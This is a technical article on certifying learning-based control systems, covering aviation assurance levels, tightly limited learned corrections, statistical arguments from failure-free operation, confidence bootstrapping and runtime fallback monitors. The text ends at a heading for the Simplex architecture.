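# Certifying learning-based control systems: fail-safe first configurations and the case for starting with tight limits

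## What certification asks of a controller that learns

A learning-based control system controls physical equipment, such as an aircraft, a car, an insulin pump or a cooling plant, using at least one component that learns its behaviour from data instead of following rules written by an engineer. In some systems, training continues after delivery. Certification is the step at which a regulator accepts evidence that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Its methods were developed for designs that engineers could fully specify and test before use.

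One way to reconcile the two is to certify the system first in a conservative configuration, with learning frozen or tightly limited, little power over the actuators, a narrow range of conditions, and a simpler controller ready to take over. Later approvals loosen the limits step by step. Whether this is a good idea depends on what engineers can prove under the restrictions and what benefits they lose. Aircraft are the natural example because aviation regulators have written down their requirements in unusual detail.

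### The feedback loop, and where learning enters it

A control system of this kind is a feedback loop. A sensor measures the state of the process, such as the pitch angle of an aircraft. The controller compares the measurement with the desired state, and the difference between them is called the error. It then sends a command to an actuator, here the elevator on the tail, which acts on the process to reduce the error. The loop repeats many times a second.

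In *Certification for Adaptive Controls*, the computer scientist John Rushby writes that a certifier wants a classical controller to bring the error smoothly to zero, without overshoot. At minimum, the controller must be stable, meaning that errors die away instead of growing. Stability depends heavily on the gain, which is how strongly the controller reacts to a given error. With too much gain and a little delay, each correction arrives late and overshoots further than the last. Engineers check stability against a mathematical model of the aircraft, but real aircraft have dents, dirt and uneven loads, so designers leave a known margin by which the gain or the delay could rise before the oscillations stopped dying away.

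An adaptive system adjusts its own parameters according to how well it is performing. A controller can also change its behaviour without learning. Many aircraft carry a table of gains for different flight conditions, often as many as 30 sets by Rushby's count, and the controller looks up the right set. *Verification of Adaptive Systems* (Wilkinson, Lynch and colleagues, 2016), a study for the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), does not count this as adaptation, because engineers worked out every entry before flight.

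Classical adaptive control is the oldest way of doing so. In its best-known form, a reference model computes how an ideal aircraft would respond to the pilot's command, and an adaptation mechanism changes the controller's gains until the real aircraft's response matches. With many of these methods, the control loop becomes less stable as adaptation gets faster, but slowing adaptation leaves the aircraft flying on the wrong gains for longer.

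Another approach is to use a trained neural network, which passes numbers through layers of weighted sums. Training adjusts the weights until the outputs match a set of examples. Wilkinson and colleagues describe a network that Goodrich and Barron Associates built to convert fuel-tank sensor signals into a fuel level, replacing a bulky lookup table. The developers trained it on the ground and kept the weights fixed after that.

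In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions, receives a numerical reward, and shifts towards actions that earn more over time, so it needs no examples of the right answer. It learns a policy, which is a rule that turns the current state into a command. In *Complex Aircraft Maneuvering using Reinforcement-Learning-Augmented Sliding Mode-Based Control*, Sayyed and Sinha (2026) used this method to train a policy for recovering a simulated F-18 fighter from a spin, and a simulator is the obvious place for such trial and error.

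### One version or an endless series

A certifier first needs to know whether the controller has stopped changing, whichever method produced it. Let θ denote all its adjustable numbers, whether gains or weights. A learned controller computes its command from the current inputs and one fixed θ. Every copy in service behaves as the tested copy did, so the test results apply to all of them.

A learning controller also carries an update rule, which computes a new θ from the old one and the latest measurements. Its command today depends on everything it has measured since delivery. After a day of flying, a fleet of 200 aircraft would contain 200 different controllers, and all of them would be different again the next day. The FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* makes the same distinction between "learned" and "learning" AI and concludes that nobody can qualify each version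 of a learning system, so the evidence has to cover the learning process itself. That evidence is much harder to supply. Wilkinson and colleagues note that one can predict an adaptive system's performance only by knowing its learning history, which doesn't exist before delivery.

A manufacturer can still improve the controller after freezing θ by collecting data in service, retraining on the ground and shipping a new version. Each new version has to go through assurance again, which limits how often the manufacturer can release one.

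### What the evidence has to show

An applicant for certification must show that a defined design meets its requirements, and the burden grows with the harm a failure could do. The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), its guidance for large aeroplanes, sorts failures by severity and sets a maximum acceptable probability for each class. A catastrophic failure, one that would kill several people and usually destroy the aircraft, must be expected no more than about once in a billion flight hours. No single failure may cause one, however unlikely that failure is.

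For software, the industry standard DO-178C assigns each program a level from A to E according to the worst effect its failure could have. *A Practical Implementation of Customized Scrum-Based Agile Framework in Aerospace Software Development* (2025) sets out how much of the code the tests must exercise at each level.

| Failure class | Worst effect | Highest average probability per flight hour | Software level | Code that tests must exercise |
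|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slight loss of safety margin | about 10⁻³ | D | No set coverage |
| Major | Significant loss of margin, possible injuries | about 10⁻⁵ | C | Every statement |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injury to a few people | about 10⁻⁷ | B | Every outcome of every decision |
| Catastrophic | Multiple deaths, usually loss of the aircraft | about 10⁻⁹ | A | Every condition that can change a decision |

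Level E covers software whose failure has no effect on safety.

Aviation needs both scales because hardware and software fail differently. Parts wear out at rates that engineers can estimate and combine. For example, if two independent channels each fail with probability 10⁻⁵ in an hour, both fail in the same hour with probability 10⁻¹⁰. Software doesn't wear out, but a mistake is present in every copy from the start and causes a failure when certain inputs trigger it. Testing every case would find the mistake, but according to the FAA's guidance, this may be impossible for complex systems because nobody can list all their states. Regulators therefore accept development assurance instead, which is a disciplined process of writing requirements, reviewing them and checking the design against them. The assurance level sets how rigorous that process must be.

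### Two assumptions that learning breaks

Development assurance depends on traceability. A requirement on the aircraft leads to requirements on a system, then on a component, and then to lines of code. A reviewer can follow this chain in either direction to find out why each line is there. The FAA writes that for a trained network "those links are broken". The network has thousands of weights in place of lines of code, and no single weight corresponds to any requirement.

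*Safety Cases for Advanced Control Software* (Alexander, Hall-May and colleagues, 2007) points out that the code that runs a network is ordinary software and could satisfy DO-178B, the previous edition of the software standard, even if nobody knew what the learned weights would make the aircraft do. Coverage targets don't help much, because the same few loops of multiplication and addition run whatever the weights are, so a handful of tests can exercise nearly every line.

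The other assumption is that engineers can know the behaviour before operation. Wilkinson and colleagues say safety assurance assumes that correct behaviour "can be specified, predicted, and verified prior to operation". A learned controller can still meet this assumption, at least in principle, because its behaviour is fixed and testers can measure it. A controller that keeps learning in operation violates both this assumption and traceability. The usual stability proof relies on a model of the aircraft that engineers fix at design time, but some adaptive controllers build their model in flight. Rushby thought advanced control theory might solve this problem with the proof, but he offered no way for such controllers to meet the rule that software must be a deterministic implementation of a fixed algorithm.

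The frozen network in the fuel gauge posed little trouble for certification. Its developers checked it against data they had kept out of training and showed mathematically that its output could not swing wildly between the test points. Wilkinson and colleagues judged the remaining concerns to be much the same as for a conventional design. But this was a favourable case, because a detailed model of the fuel system could supply the right answers for comparison. A network that reads camera images has no such reference. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) puts the present boundary at level C. It cites learned components that fit conventional assurance up to that level in selected uses, such as classifying runway signs, and finds standard methods insufficient above it. The European working group EUROCAE *WG-114* is developing an industry standard to fill the gap, but it is still a draft,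 with publication due on 31 December 2026.

### The settings of a conservative configuration

A conservative configuration reduces what the evidence has to cover. The most basic one freezes the parameters, so there is only one version of the controller to certify instead of an endless series. But a frozen controller can handle only the situations its developers thought of and those that lie between them. Alexander and colleagues expected a controller that learns in service to cope better with damage nobody had imagined, though they called this a hypothesis.

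Designers can also limit the learned component's authority, meaning how far it may move the actuators. They can cap an angle, a rate or a dose, or they can apply the limit before commands reach the actuators. *Autopilot-Preserving Residual Q-Learning with HJB-Inspired Finite-Action Risk Filtering* (2026) leaves a drone's autopilot unchanged and lets the learned component adjust only the target that the autopilot follows. Engineers can inspect every intervention and switch the learned component off, but the autopilot's response limits what that component can achieve.

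Restricting the operating domain, for instance to certain speeds, weather or patients, leaves fewer conditions to test and lets the same amount of training data cover them more densely. EASA, the European Union's aviation safety agency, defines AI assurance as evidence that a system works safely within its declared domain. Something then has to keep the system inside that domain or detect when it has left.

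Wilkinson and colleagues discuss a simple version of a monitor with a fallback controller. The system may estimate a parameter only within a range already shown to be safe, and if the estimate strays outside that range, the monitor reverts to a fixed value in the middle. They add that the sudden jump could itself upset the aircraft and needs its own analysis. For systems that adapt the control gains directly, they doubt that a usable fallback would always exist.

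Having a person approve each command works for slow decisions. A person can check a proposed route before an aircraft follows it, but can't approve elevator movements many times a second.

Finally, a developer can start with functions whose failure would do little harm. The FAA's roadmap recommends building experience this way, and suggests that on a small drone even a system that could cause loss of control might need only level D. The experience transfers to a harder function only as far as that function resembles the earlier ones.

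### When stopping is not an option

The fallback's job depends on whether the process has a safe resting state. A train usually has one, because it can brake and stand still. Its control system can therefore be fail-safe in the everyday sense, stopping the train whenever there is serious doubt. An aircraft in flight has no such state, so its control system must be fail-operational, which means that something must still fly the aircraft after a failure. Cars and insulin pumps fall somewhere between. Stopping a car in a fast lane is dangerous, and shutting off an insulin pump prevents an overdose, but the pump can stay off only briefly because the patient needs insulin.

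In FAA guidance, the "fail-safe design concept" includes backup systems that keep a function going after a failure, so it covers much of what other industries call fail-operational. The distinction affects cost because a system that is fail-safe in the narrower sense may need only a monitor and a brake, whereas a fail-operational one needs a second working controller that can take over from whatever state the learned controller leaves the system in.

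### A correction with a limit

The simplest form of limited authority fits in one line:

command = conventional command + learned correction, clipped to ±L

Clipping leaves small corrections unchanged and cuts larger ones back to the limit, L. Suppose L is 2 degrees of elevator. If the conventional controller commands 5 degrees and the network outputs a correction of 9, the correction is cut to 2 and the elevator moves to 7 degrees.

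With L = 0 the learned part has no effect and the system is the conventional one, which engineers already know how to certify. *Constrained Policy Optimization via Sampling-Based Weight-Space Projection* (2025) also starts with a learned correction of exactly zero, so its system begins as the certified controller. The method then keeps the system safe by restricting how the weights may change rather than by clipping.

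A small L is a conservative first configuration because it limits how much deviation the learned correction can cause. Suppose that at each step the conventional controller removes a tenth of any deviation and the learned correction adds at most L. The correction can then never account for more than L + 0.9L + 0.81L + … = 10L. If the conventional controller removes only a hundredth at each step, the bound is 100L. So a limit that is harmless on an aircraft that recovers quickly from deviations may be far too large on one that recovers slowly.

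This argument doesn't depend on what the learned part computes, so it holds for a network that is frozen, badly trained or still learning. Alexander and colleagues made a similar proposal, to assure the bounds on an adaptive controller instead of its behaviour.

The arithmetic assumes a linear loop, one that responds in proportion to its inputs, and real aircraft only approximate that. *Reinforcement Learning Optimized Flight Control for Interception of High-Altitude Maneuvering Targets* (2026) warns that a vehicle can pass every linear stability check and still be unstable at some flight condition, especially at hypersonic speeds. It proposes limiting a learned change to the controller's gains in a way that preserves the usual stability margins. Certification could then proceed much as it does today, though the controller would perform somewhat worse than a less restricted learned design.

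Tight limits can also help performance. In *Stability-Aligned Residual Adaptation for Rapid Recovery from Dynamics Shifts*, Jayasinghe, Gontero and colleagues (2026) added a bounded correction, learned during operation, to the frozen walking policy of a simulated four-legged robot, then abruptly raised the friction. The average total reward was 17,233 for the frozen policy alone, 9,470 for a version that kept retraining itself, and 18,783 for the frozen policy with the bounded correction. The ranking was the same after a change in the robot's weight or a loss of motor strength, though in the motor case the gap between the frozen and self-retraining versions was well within the scatter. This favours limited learning over unlimited learning, but it would not satisfy a certifier, because the underlying controller was itself a neural network whose stability was assumed rather than proved.

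Each increase of L needs its own evidence. Raising L from 2 degrees to 4 doubles the worst-case bound and lets through commands whose effects nobody has observed, because the clip cut them off in every earlier flight. If a fault in the learned part could now do more damage, its failure may also be classed as more severe, which would require a higher assurance level.

The purpose of the learning determines how soon anyone would want a larger L. Rushby saw most promise in fine adjustments, such as trimming each aircraft for efficiency, which may never need much authority. He was not persuaded by the case for using learning to rescue damaged aircraft and preferred to build better aircraft. Alexander and colleagues took nearly the opposite view, that adaptive control is mainly valuable for keeping an aircraft flying in conditions a conventional controller cannot handle. If they are right, a tight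 first configuration holds back most of the benefit that justified the learning, because a damaged aircraft may need the large and unusual commands that the clip removes.

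## What safe operation can prove: the statistical case for limited first use

The most direct argument for loosening a limit is that the system has run under it for a long time without anything going wrong. One can calculate how much such a record proves, and it is often less than people expect.

### Three divided by p

Take a system that fails with the same unknown probability p on every trial, independently of the other trials. A trial can be a flight, an hour or a mile. The chance of n trials in a row without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. If p were large, a long clean run would be a remarkable piece of luck, so the run is evidence that p is small. By convention, 95% confidence rules out every p that would have produced the clean run less than 5% of the time. The boundary is where

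(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives n ≈ 3/p

because for small p the logarithm of 1 − p is close to −p, and the logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. So it takes about 3,000 clean trials to show that p is below one in a thousand. For 99% confidence the 3 becomes 4.6, and Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*, give the figure as 4,602 trials. They add two conditions. Whoever judges the trials must recognise every failure, and each kind of situation must turn up in the trials as often as it will in real use. The value of p must also stay put. A learning controller has no fixed p, so the rule strictly applies only while the parameters are frozen.

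The limit for catastrophic failures in aviation is one in a billion per flight hour. Under the rule of three, demonstrating that rate requires three billion failure-free hours, which would take 1,000 aircraft flying day and night about 340 years. The limit is not excessive. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, note that a critical system that meets it still has about a one in ten chance of causing at least one such failure in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years, and each aircraft has many critical systems.

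Kalra and Paddock made the same calculation for self-driving cars in a 2016 report for RAND, a US research organisation. A news article on the report, *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles*, gives the inputs as 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles and 95% confidence. Dividing three by that rate gives the distance the cars would have to drive without a death, 275 million miles. Strigini points out in *Trustworthy quantitative arguments for the safety of AVs* that this would take 100 cars 12.5 years of continuous driving at 25 miles an hour. It would show only that the cars are no worse than the average driver, and that average includes drunk drivers. Waymo's driverless taxis passed 200 million miles only in February 2026, according to *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026), and they used more than one version of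 the software over that distance.

In December 2025 the safety engineer Phil Koopman wrote on a mailing list that the RAND paper was dated, because later work has explored many limits to such a calculation. In a reply titled *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, Ladkin (2025) saw nothing dated in either the question or the arithmetic. The two positions are compatible, because Koopman listed reasons why a completed count of miles might still fail to show that the cars are acceptably safe. Those reasons make the problem harder.

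### Why testing cannot reach the highest requirements

Littlewood and Strigini reached their pessimistic conclusion slightly differently, by imagining an observer who starts with no opinion about the failure rate and then watches t₀ hours of operation without a failure. For this observer, the probability of a further t hours without failure is t₀/(t₀ + t). After 1,000 failure-free hours, there is an even chance of another 1,000, and an even chance of a billion more requires watching a billion first. Someone who wants an even chance of a million failure-free hours but can test for only a thousand must more or less believe, before the test begins, that the system will run that long without failing.

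Another way to try to justify such a belief is to test the system, fix each fault as it appears, and extrapolate the improvement. In the test records of one command and control system, the total running time grew nearly twelvefold between the 40th failure and the 130th, but the estimated mean time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. Frequent faults appear early, and the remaining ones are rare. In some large programs, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running. A fix can also introduce a new fault, and there is no limit to how bad that fault might be. Retraining a network after a failure is also a fix, and probably a riskier one, because nobody can confine its effect to the situation that went wrong.

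A good record with a development method helps little either. If the last ten products all met their target, and the assessor had no earlier opinion, the chance that the next will do so is 11/12. Separate teams can write several versions of a program to guard against each other's mistakes, but the versions tend to fail together on the inputs that are hard for everyone. Mathematical proofs concern a description of the system, and the description may be wrong. Littlewood and Strigini thought that combining all these would support somewhat stronger claims, though still far short of one in a billion. Even if engineers built a system that reliable, they would not know it until the system had been used a great deal.

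Readers often took this to mean that no one can ever claim better than about 10⁻⁴ or 10⁻⁵. Looking back at the paper in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) denied setting any such number, since the limit depends on the system and the evidence. They wrote that fast computers had made much longer simulated tests possible, but that the doubt then shifts to whether the simulator and the program that marks the results are right. They also wrote that society can instead accept a looser requirement at the start of a system's life and openly decide to bear the risk, an option directly relevant to conservative configurations.

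Another option is to require less of the complicated part. Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues describe how this happened in the early 1990s at Sizewell B, a British nuclear reactor. The software that was to shut the reactor down in an emergency had to fail no more than once in 10,000 demands, and the experts could not agree that the evidence supported this. The reactor also had a simpler backup protection system built in hardware. A review found that the evidence justified a stronger reliability claim for the hardware than anyone had made, so the software could be allowed one failure in 1,000 demands. The regulator accepted that figure based on the quality of the development work and the analysis of the code. Statistical tests later supported it with high confidence. By the 3/p rule, demonstrating a rate of one in 1,000 takes a few thousand trials, which a laboratory can run.

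### Doubt about the analysis dominates the early risk

Regulators do of course admit systems that nobody has tested for a billion hours. They rely on analysis and on a disciplined development process, and both can be mistaken. Strigini (2025), in *Undependable dependability claims, and the regulators' plight*, asks what risk a passenger takes on a newly certified type of airliner. Suppose that 90% of new types really do have an accident probability of at most 10⁻⁷ per flight, as their certificates imply, and that 10% turn out much worse, at 10⁻². Then the risk on a flight in a new type is at most

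0.9 × 10⁻⁷ + 0.1 × 10⁻² ≈ 10⁻³

which is 10,000 times the certified figure. Almost all of it comes from the second term. More analysis that pushed the claim from 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁹ without making it any more likely to be true would change nothing.

The 10% is an illustration, not a measured rate. *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2022) gives two examples from spaceflight of how bad the bad case can be. Early Space Shuttle software had a 1 in 67 chance per flight of failing to start properly, and the first control system of the Ariane 5 rocket was certain to destroy it. If an assessor can't cap the probability of failure in the bad case, the risk on the first mission is about 0.1, as Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2024) calculate for a similar example.

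Safe operation then brings the figure down, and Bayes' rule says by how much. Write y for the claimed failure probability (10⁻⁷) and z for the bad case. After n missions without an accident, the risk on the next one is

[0.9 y(1 − y)ⁿ + 0.1 z(1 − z)ⁿ] / [0.9(1 − y)ⁿ + 0.1(1 − z)ⁿ]

The weight of each possibility is proportional to its initial probability times the probability of a clean record if it were true. Suppose n is 1,000 and z is 10⁻². A system with that failure rate would survive 1,000 missions only about once in 23,000 tries. The clean record therefore reduces the 10% doubt to about five in a million, and the risk falls to 1.5 × 10⁻⁷, close to the original claim.

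That result depends on knowing that the failure probability in the bad case, z, is 10⁻². If z may take any value, the assessor has to find the one that leaves the most risk. After 1,000 clean missions, a very large z is no longer credible, and a very small z adds little risk, so the worst value lies in between, near 1/1,000. A system with that failure probability has a 37% chance of a clean record, so the record reduces the 10% doubt only to about 4%. The remaining risk of failure is 4% of 1/1,000, or about 4 × 10⁻⁵ per mission.

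| Safe missions so far | Risk on the next if the bad case is 10⁻² | Risk on the next if the bad case could be anything |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10⁻³ | 0.1 |
| 100 | 4 × 10⁻⁴ | 4 × 10⁻⁴ |
| 1,000 | 1.5 × 10⁻⁷ | 4 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 10,000 | 10⁻⁷ | 4 × 10⁻⁶ |

The right-hand column falls only in inverse proportion to the number of missions. It would take around 400,000 missions for the added risk from the remaining doubt to fall to the level of the claimed risk.

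The search for the worst value is an instance of conservative Bayesian inference. Ordinary Bayesian inference needs a prior distribution, which assigns a probability to every possible failure rate before any operation. Engineers can rarely justify a full prior, and a convenient guess may be badly optimistic. In the conservative method, they state only what they can defend, such as "90% sure that p is at most 10⁻⁷", and then use the most pessimistic result from all the priors that fit that statement. Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues proved in 2011 that, for the risk on the next trial, the worst prior always puts all its probability on two values, the claimed value and one that depends on the length of the record.

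The number of miles required depends on the assessor's starting confidence. The 2022 bootstrapping paper reports that showing the cars meet the RAND target would take 69 million miles instead of 275 million if the assessor began 90% confident that they were a hundred times safer than required. Strigini adds that with only 10% prior confidence, the conservative method requires more miles than RAND did.

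It also gives a reason to restrict first use. Strigini recommends "backup claims", which hold even if the main claim is false. A tight limit on authority with a verified fallback could support one. Suppose the limit and fallback guarantee an accident probability of at most 10⁻⁴, however wrong the analysis of the learned controller may be. The estimated accident probability for the first mission then becomes roughly 0.1 × 10⁻⁴, or 10⁻⁵, a hundred times lower than before. This benefit shrinks as the operating record grows, because after 10,000 missions without an accident the record alone already supports a lower figure.

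### Confidence bootstrapping

The bootstrapping paper turns this into a rule for enlarging a fleet. It gives up the claim that a system is safe for its whole life and asks how likely the system is to get through the next period without a mishap. The procedure is:

1. Before operation starts, the assessor states a prior probability P that the system has no dangerous design fault at all, so that its failure probability is exactly zero.
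2. Whoever authorises operation decides what risk of a mishap to accept in the next period, for instance 5%.
3. After an amount T of operation without a mishap, conservative Bayesian inference gives a multiple k, such that the risk over a further k × T stays within the accepted 5% even for the worst prior. This multiple depends only on P and the accepted risk.
4. The fleet operates for up to k × T more. If there is still no mishap, the record has grown to (k + 1) × T, and the next allowance is k times that.

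With P at 0.92 and an accepted risk of 5%, k is 5. One vehicle-year without a mishap justifies five more, and the resulting six justify another thirty. Bishop and colleagues tabulate the prior that each step size requires:

| Next period as a multiple of the record (k) | Prior needed for 90% confidence of no mishap | For 95% | For 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.26 | 0.50 | 0.86 |
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.82 | 0.96 |
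| 5 | 0.84 | 0.92 | 0.98 |
| 10 | 0.86 | 0.93 | 0.99 |
| 100 | 0.89 | 0.95 | 0.99 |

An assessor can make up for weak prior evidence by keeping the next period of operation short relative to the record. In the top row, where the next period is a fifth as long as the record, an assessor who gives the system only an even chance of being fault-free can still be 95% confident about that period. In the bottom row, the prior has to be about as high as the confidence sought, so the record adds almost nothing.

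In the first period, there is no record of safe operation to draw on. With P at 0.92, the worst-case risk is therefore 8%, above the agreed limit of 5%, so something else, most obviously a fallback, has to cover the difference. The chance of a mishap over the system's entire life is also at most 8%, however fast the fleet grows, because only a faulty system can fail, and it eventually will. Slow growth keeps the fleet small when a fault appears, so there is less to recall and less further harm before someone stops operation.

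A growing fleet uses up its allowance faster than a constant one. With a constant fleet and k equal to 5, two clean months cover the next ten. If the factory adds vehicles at a steady rate, a clean year covers only about the next 1.45 years. Bishop and colleagues work through an example in which a pilot with five vehicles runs for 24 months before production begins at ten vehicles a month. The pilot's record allows another 600 vehicle-months, which would last the original five vehicles ten years but lasts only ten months once production begins. Starting production at three vehicles a month and moving to ten a year later keeps the remaining cover from dropping below about 15 months. These fleets are hypothetical, and the paper includes no case in which a regulator used the rule.

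Whether P can be near 0.92 depends on the machine. For a self-driving crane in a factory or a truck in a mine, Bishop and colleagues think a monitor could be simple enough to have a high probability of being perfect. They do not think so for cars in ordinary traffic, where dangerous situations are too varied and a car that brakes whenever it is unsure would be useless. For cars, they start from 80% confidence that the accident rate is below 10⁻⁸ per kilometre and accept a 10% risk of a mishap, which gives k = 3. One test car in the first month can become three in the second and nine in the third. The 13 vehicle-months accumulated by then justify 39 more, or a little over four months for the nine cars. The approximation holds only for about the first 100 vehicle-months. Beyond that, the small accident rate of even a good car adds up to a risk that the calculation leaves out.

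A single mishap invalidates the argument. This seems right for early operation, because a car that should have one serious accident in 100 million kilometres and has one in its first 100,000 is probably less safe than its makers think. Later on, even an acceptably safe fleet will have accidents, and the method cannot determine whether they were bad luck, so it covers only the beginning of a system's life. Predicting a run of future missions also needs separate mathematics, since the prior that is worst for the next trial may not be the worst for the next thousand. Salako and Muhammad (2025) have since derived further worst-case results for such runs in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*.

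### Does the evidence survive a wider domain?

The reasoning so far assumes that future trials will resemble past ones, but widening the operating limits deliberately changes the conditions. A thousand calm flights in daylight may be very weak evidence of how a system will handle gusts at night. Littlewood and Strigini wrote in 1993 that nobody could use tests of a program in one environment to predict its reliability in another, because nobody knew how to measure how demanding an environment was. If this were the only consideration, safe operation under tight initial limits would justify trust only within those limits.

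*Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) shows that some of the evidence can carry over, given one extra belief. It considers a self-driving car that has operated in a city through autumn and winter and will now operate there in spring and summer, with the car and the roads unchanged. In the paper's numerical example, the assessor is 80% confident, for each season, that the car fails in fewer than one in 10,000 traffic scenarios. The assessor is also 90% confident that summer is no worse than winter, because adverse scenarios such as rain and poor visibility make up 14% of winter driving and 9% of summer driving.

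The assessor wants to show that the car fails in fewer than one in 1,000 summer scenarios. After 200 failure-free summer scenarios alone, the worst-case confidence in this claim is 84.4%. Adding 1,000 failure-free winter scenarios raises it to 89.9%, about as much as adding 120 summer scenarios would. Further winter driving adds less and less confidence, because the final level depends on the assessor's beliefs as well as the amount of driving.

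An exchange rate of about eight to one is better than nothing, but it applies to the favourable case of moving from a harder domain to an easier one. Widening usually goes the other way, adding the rain, darkness or faster roads that the first approval left out. An assessor can't justify 90% confidence that such a domain is no worse, and without that confidence the model doesn't support carrying the old evidence over. Strigini describes testing deliberately in demanding conditions in order to deploy in milder ones. Developers can reconcile this with a cautious start by doing the demanding tests in simulation or on a closed track, where a failure hurts no one, and keeping early service well inside what the tests covered.

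A wider domain normally contains the old one, so the old record remains partly useful. If 95% of missions will still take place in the familiar conditions, the record still applies to those missions, provided the system itself has not changed. Only the other 5% lack evidence. If the failure probability in the new conditions could be as high as 10⁻², those missions contribute at most 5 × 10⁻⁴ to the average risk, and an operator can reduce this further by introducing the new conditions more slowly. This repeats the bootstrapping process, starting with no record in the new conditions.

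This approach does not work for increases in authority. When engineers raise the limit L on a learned correction from 2 degrees of elevator to 4, the aircraft may behave differently even on missions it has already flown, wherever the old limit was cutting the command back. The Warwick model covers only a fixed system, with software changes left to future work. The statistics therefore provide less support for increasing authority than for operating in a new season or city. The case for an increase has to rest mainly on an argument about the fallback or on a model of how the aircraft responds.

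### What the operator has to record

The calculations also assume that the logs contain the right data. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, examine a monitor that either lets a driving command through or intervenes. It can fail by intervening needlessly or by missing a real danger. Many logs record that a failure happened but not which kind. As long as there are no failures, the monitor needs the same number of decisions for 95% confidence whether or not the logs distinguish the two kinds.

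After one failure, knowing its type greatly affects how much further evidence an assessor needs. In Salako and Muhammad's example, the monitor makes about 9 × 10¹¹ correct decisions and then one mistake. An assessor who knows the type of mistake, and assumes only that neither type is impossible, needs about 10¹³ further clean decisions to regain the lost confidence. An assessor who does not know the type calculates a figure about a thousand times smaller. Knowing the type raises the figure because a sceptic may believe that a good monitor would hardly ever make that type of mistake, so seeing one is strong evidence that the monitor is bad. If the sceptic can't rule out that a good monitor never makes it, no amount of further operation restores confidence. An assessor whose log omits the type therefore reaches a more optimistic conclusion, even though the method is supposed to be conservative.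 Salako and Muhammad advise doing the calculation for every type the failure might have been and keeping the worst result.

If a monitor brakes and no accident follows, the safe outcome doesn't show that braking was necessary. Analysts have to reconstruct what would have happened without the intervention, using data recorded just before it. The same is true when a learned controller's commands are clipped or replaced by a fallback. An operator who stores only the commands that reached the actuators will have a safety record for the protected system but almost no information about the learned controller, whose limits the operator hopes to loosen.

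Salako and Muhammad also drop the assumption that trials are independent. Confidence then rises with the first clean trials, as before, but later declines and eventually falls towards zero. This happens because a very long clean run starts to look like the product of a long benign stretch, in which even a poor monitor would have had little chance to fail. The more the assessor doubts independence, the sooner the decline starts. Such long benign stretches are likely in a narrow operating domain.

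## Certifying a simple fallback around an uncertified controller

A system awaiting its first approval has no service record, so the case for approving it has to come from its design. Engineers can leave the learned controller unverified and surround it with simpler parts that they can verify. A monitor tracks the system's state, and a fallback controller takes over before that state becomes dangerous. Engineers call this runtime assurance because it keeps the system safe during operation instead of proving the learned controller correct beforehand.

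### What the safety case has to claim

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. In 2007 there were no existing safety cases for adaptive flight control, so Alexander and colleagues worked out from first principles which claims such a case would need. They divided an aircraft's behaviour into normal, abnormal but safe, and unsafe, and assumed that conventional control could already produce the normal behaviour. The adaptive controller then has to make some of the unsafe situations safe without adding risk elsewhere.

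They saw two ways to argue that the risk is acceptable. One is for the developer to show that the adaptive system is at least as safe as a conventional one. The adaptive system must behave the same wherever the conventional system is safe, apart from differences too small to affect flight, and it must also be safe in some situations that the conventional system can't handle. Engineers can check the first requirement "back to back", by giving both controllers the same inputs and comparing the results. They can't check the second this way, so the evidence has to come from simulations of assumed damage.

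Alternatively, the developer can argue that the risk is as low as reasonably practicable by showing that only adaptation can provide the benefit, that the remaining risk is tolerable, and that the burden of reducing it further would outweigh the gain. For a first approval, comparing the system with a conventional one is probably easier, because a tight limit on the learned correction keeps their behavior similar.

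Both arguments require a bound on what the adaptive controller can do, which engineers can build into the controller or impose with a monitor. Alexander and colleagues preferred to limit the motion of the whole aircraft, because limits on each actuator could restrict commands that a damaged aircraft needs. They left others to determine whether the sensors could supply enough information to limit motion this way.

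A limit on motion can allow the learned correction more authority. Suppose again that a conventional controller removes a tenth of any deviation at each step, and that the learned correction can add at most 3 degrees at each step. With clipping alone, the deviation could build up to 30 degrees. With a monitor that switches the correction off whenever the deviation exceeds 7.7 degrees, the deviation can reach at most 0.9 × 7.7 + 3, or just under 10 degrees, before the conventional controller brings it down. The same correction can then cause only a third as much deviation, provided that the monitor works.

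For built-in bounds, Alexander and colleagues pointed to a neural network designed by Kurd, Kelly and Austin, which made it possible to assure limits on the output without predicting the output itself. The network stores its knowledge as fuzzy rules, if-then statements whose conditions can be partly true, such as "if the engine is rather hot, reduce the fuel a little". In *Using Safety Critical Artificial Neural Networks in Gas Turbine Aero-Engine Control*, Kurd and Kelly (2005) applied such a network to a jet engine, with constraints to prevent the failures they had identified in advance. *Using fuzzy self-organising maps for safety critical systems* (Kurd and Kelly, 2007) describes a later version that was meant to let a certifier analyse the rules themselves.

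If a network's output is a weighted average of what its rules recommend, the output can't fall outside the range of those recommendations. Engineers can therefore limit the output by limiting what each rule can recommend, and can set different limits for different operating conditions. This works only for networks built from readable rules, which excludes the large networks that interpret camera images.

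If a controller finishes adapting before delivery, the remaining work is validation and ordinary software verification. If it keeps adapting in flight, the developer must also show that adaptation never degrades control where control was already safe, and that it can't corrupt the software for normal flight. The second claim is much easier to support when the adaptive part is kept separate from a conventional controller. Alexander and colleagues thought it very unlikely that all their proposed arguments would hold up over time, since none came from a real certification.

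### Sha's Simplex architecture

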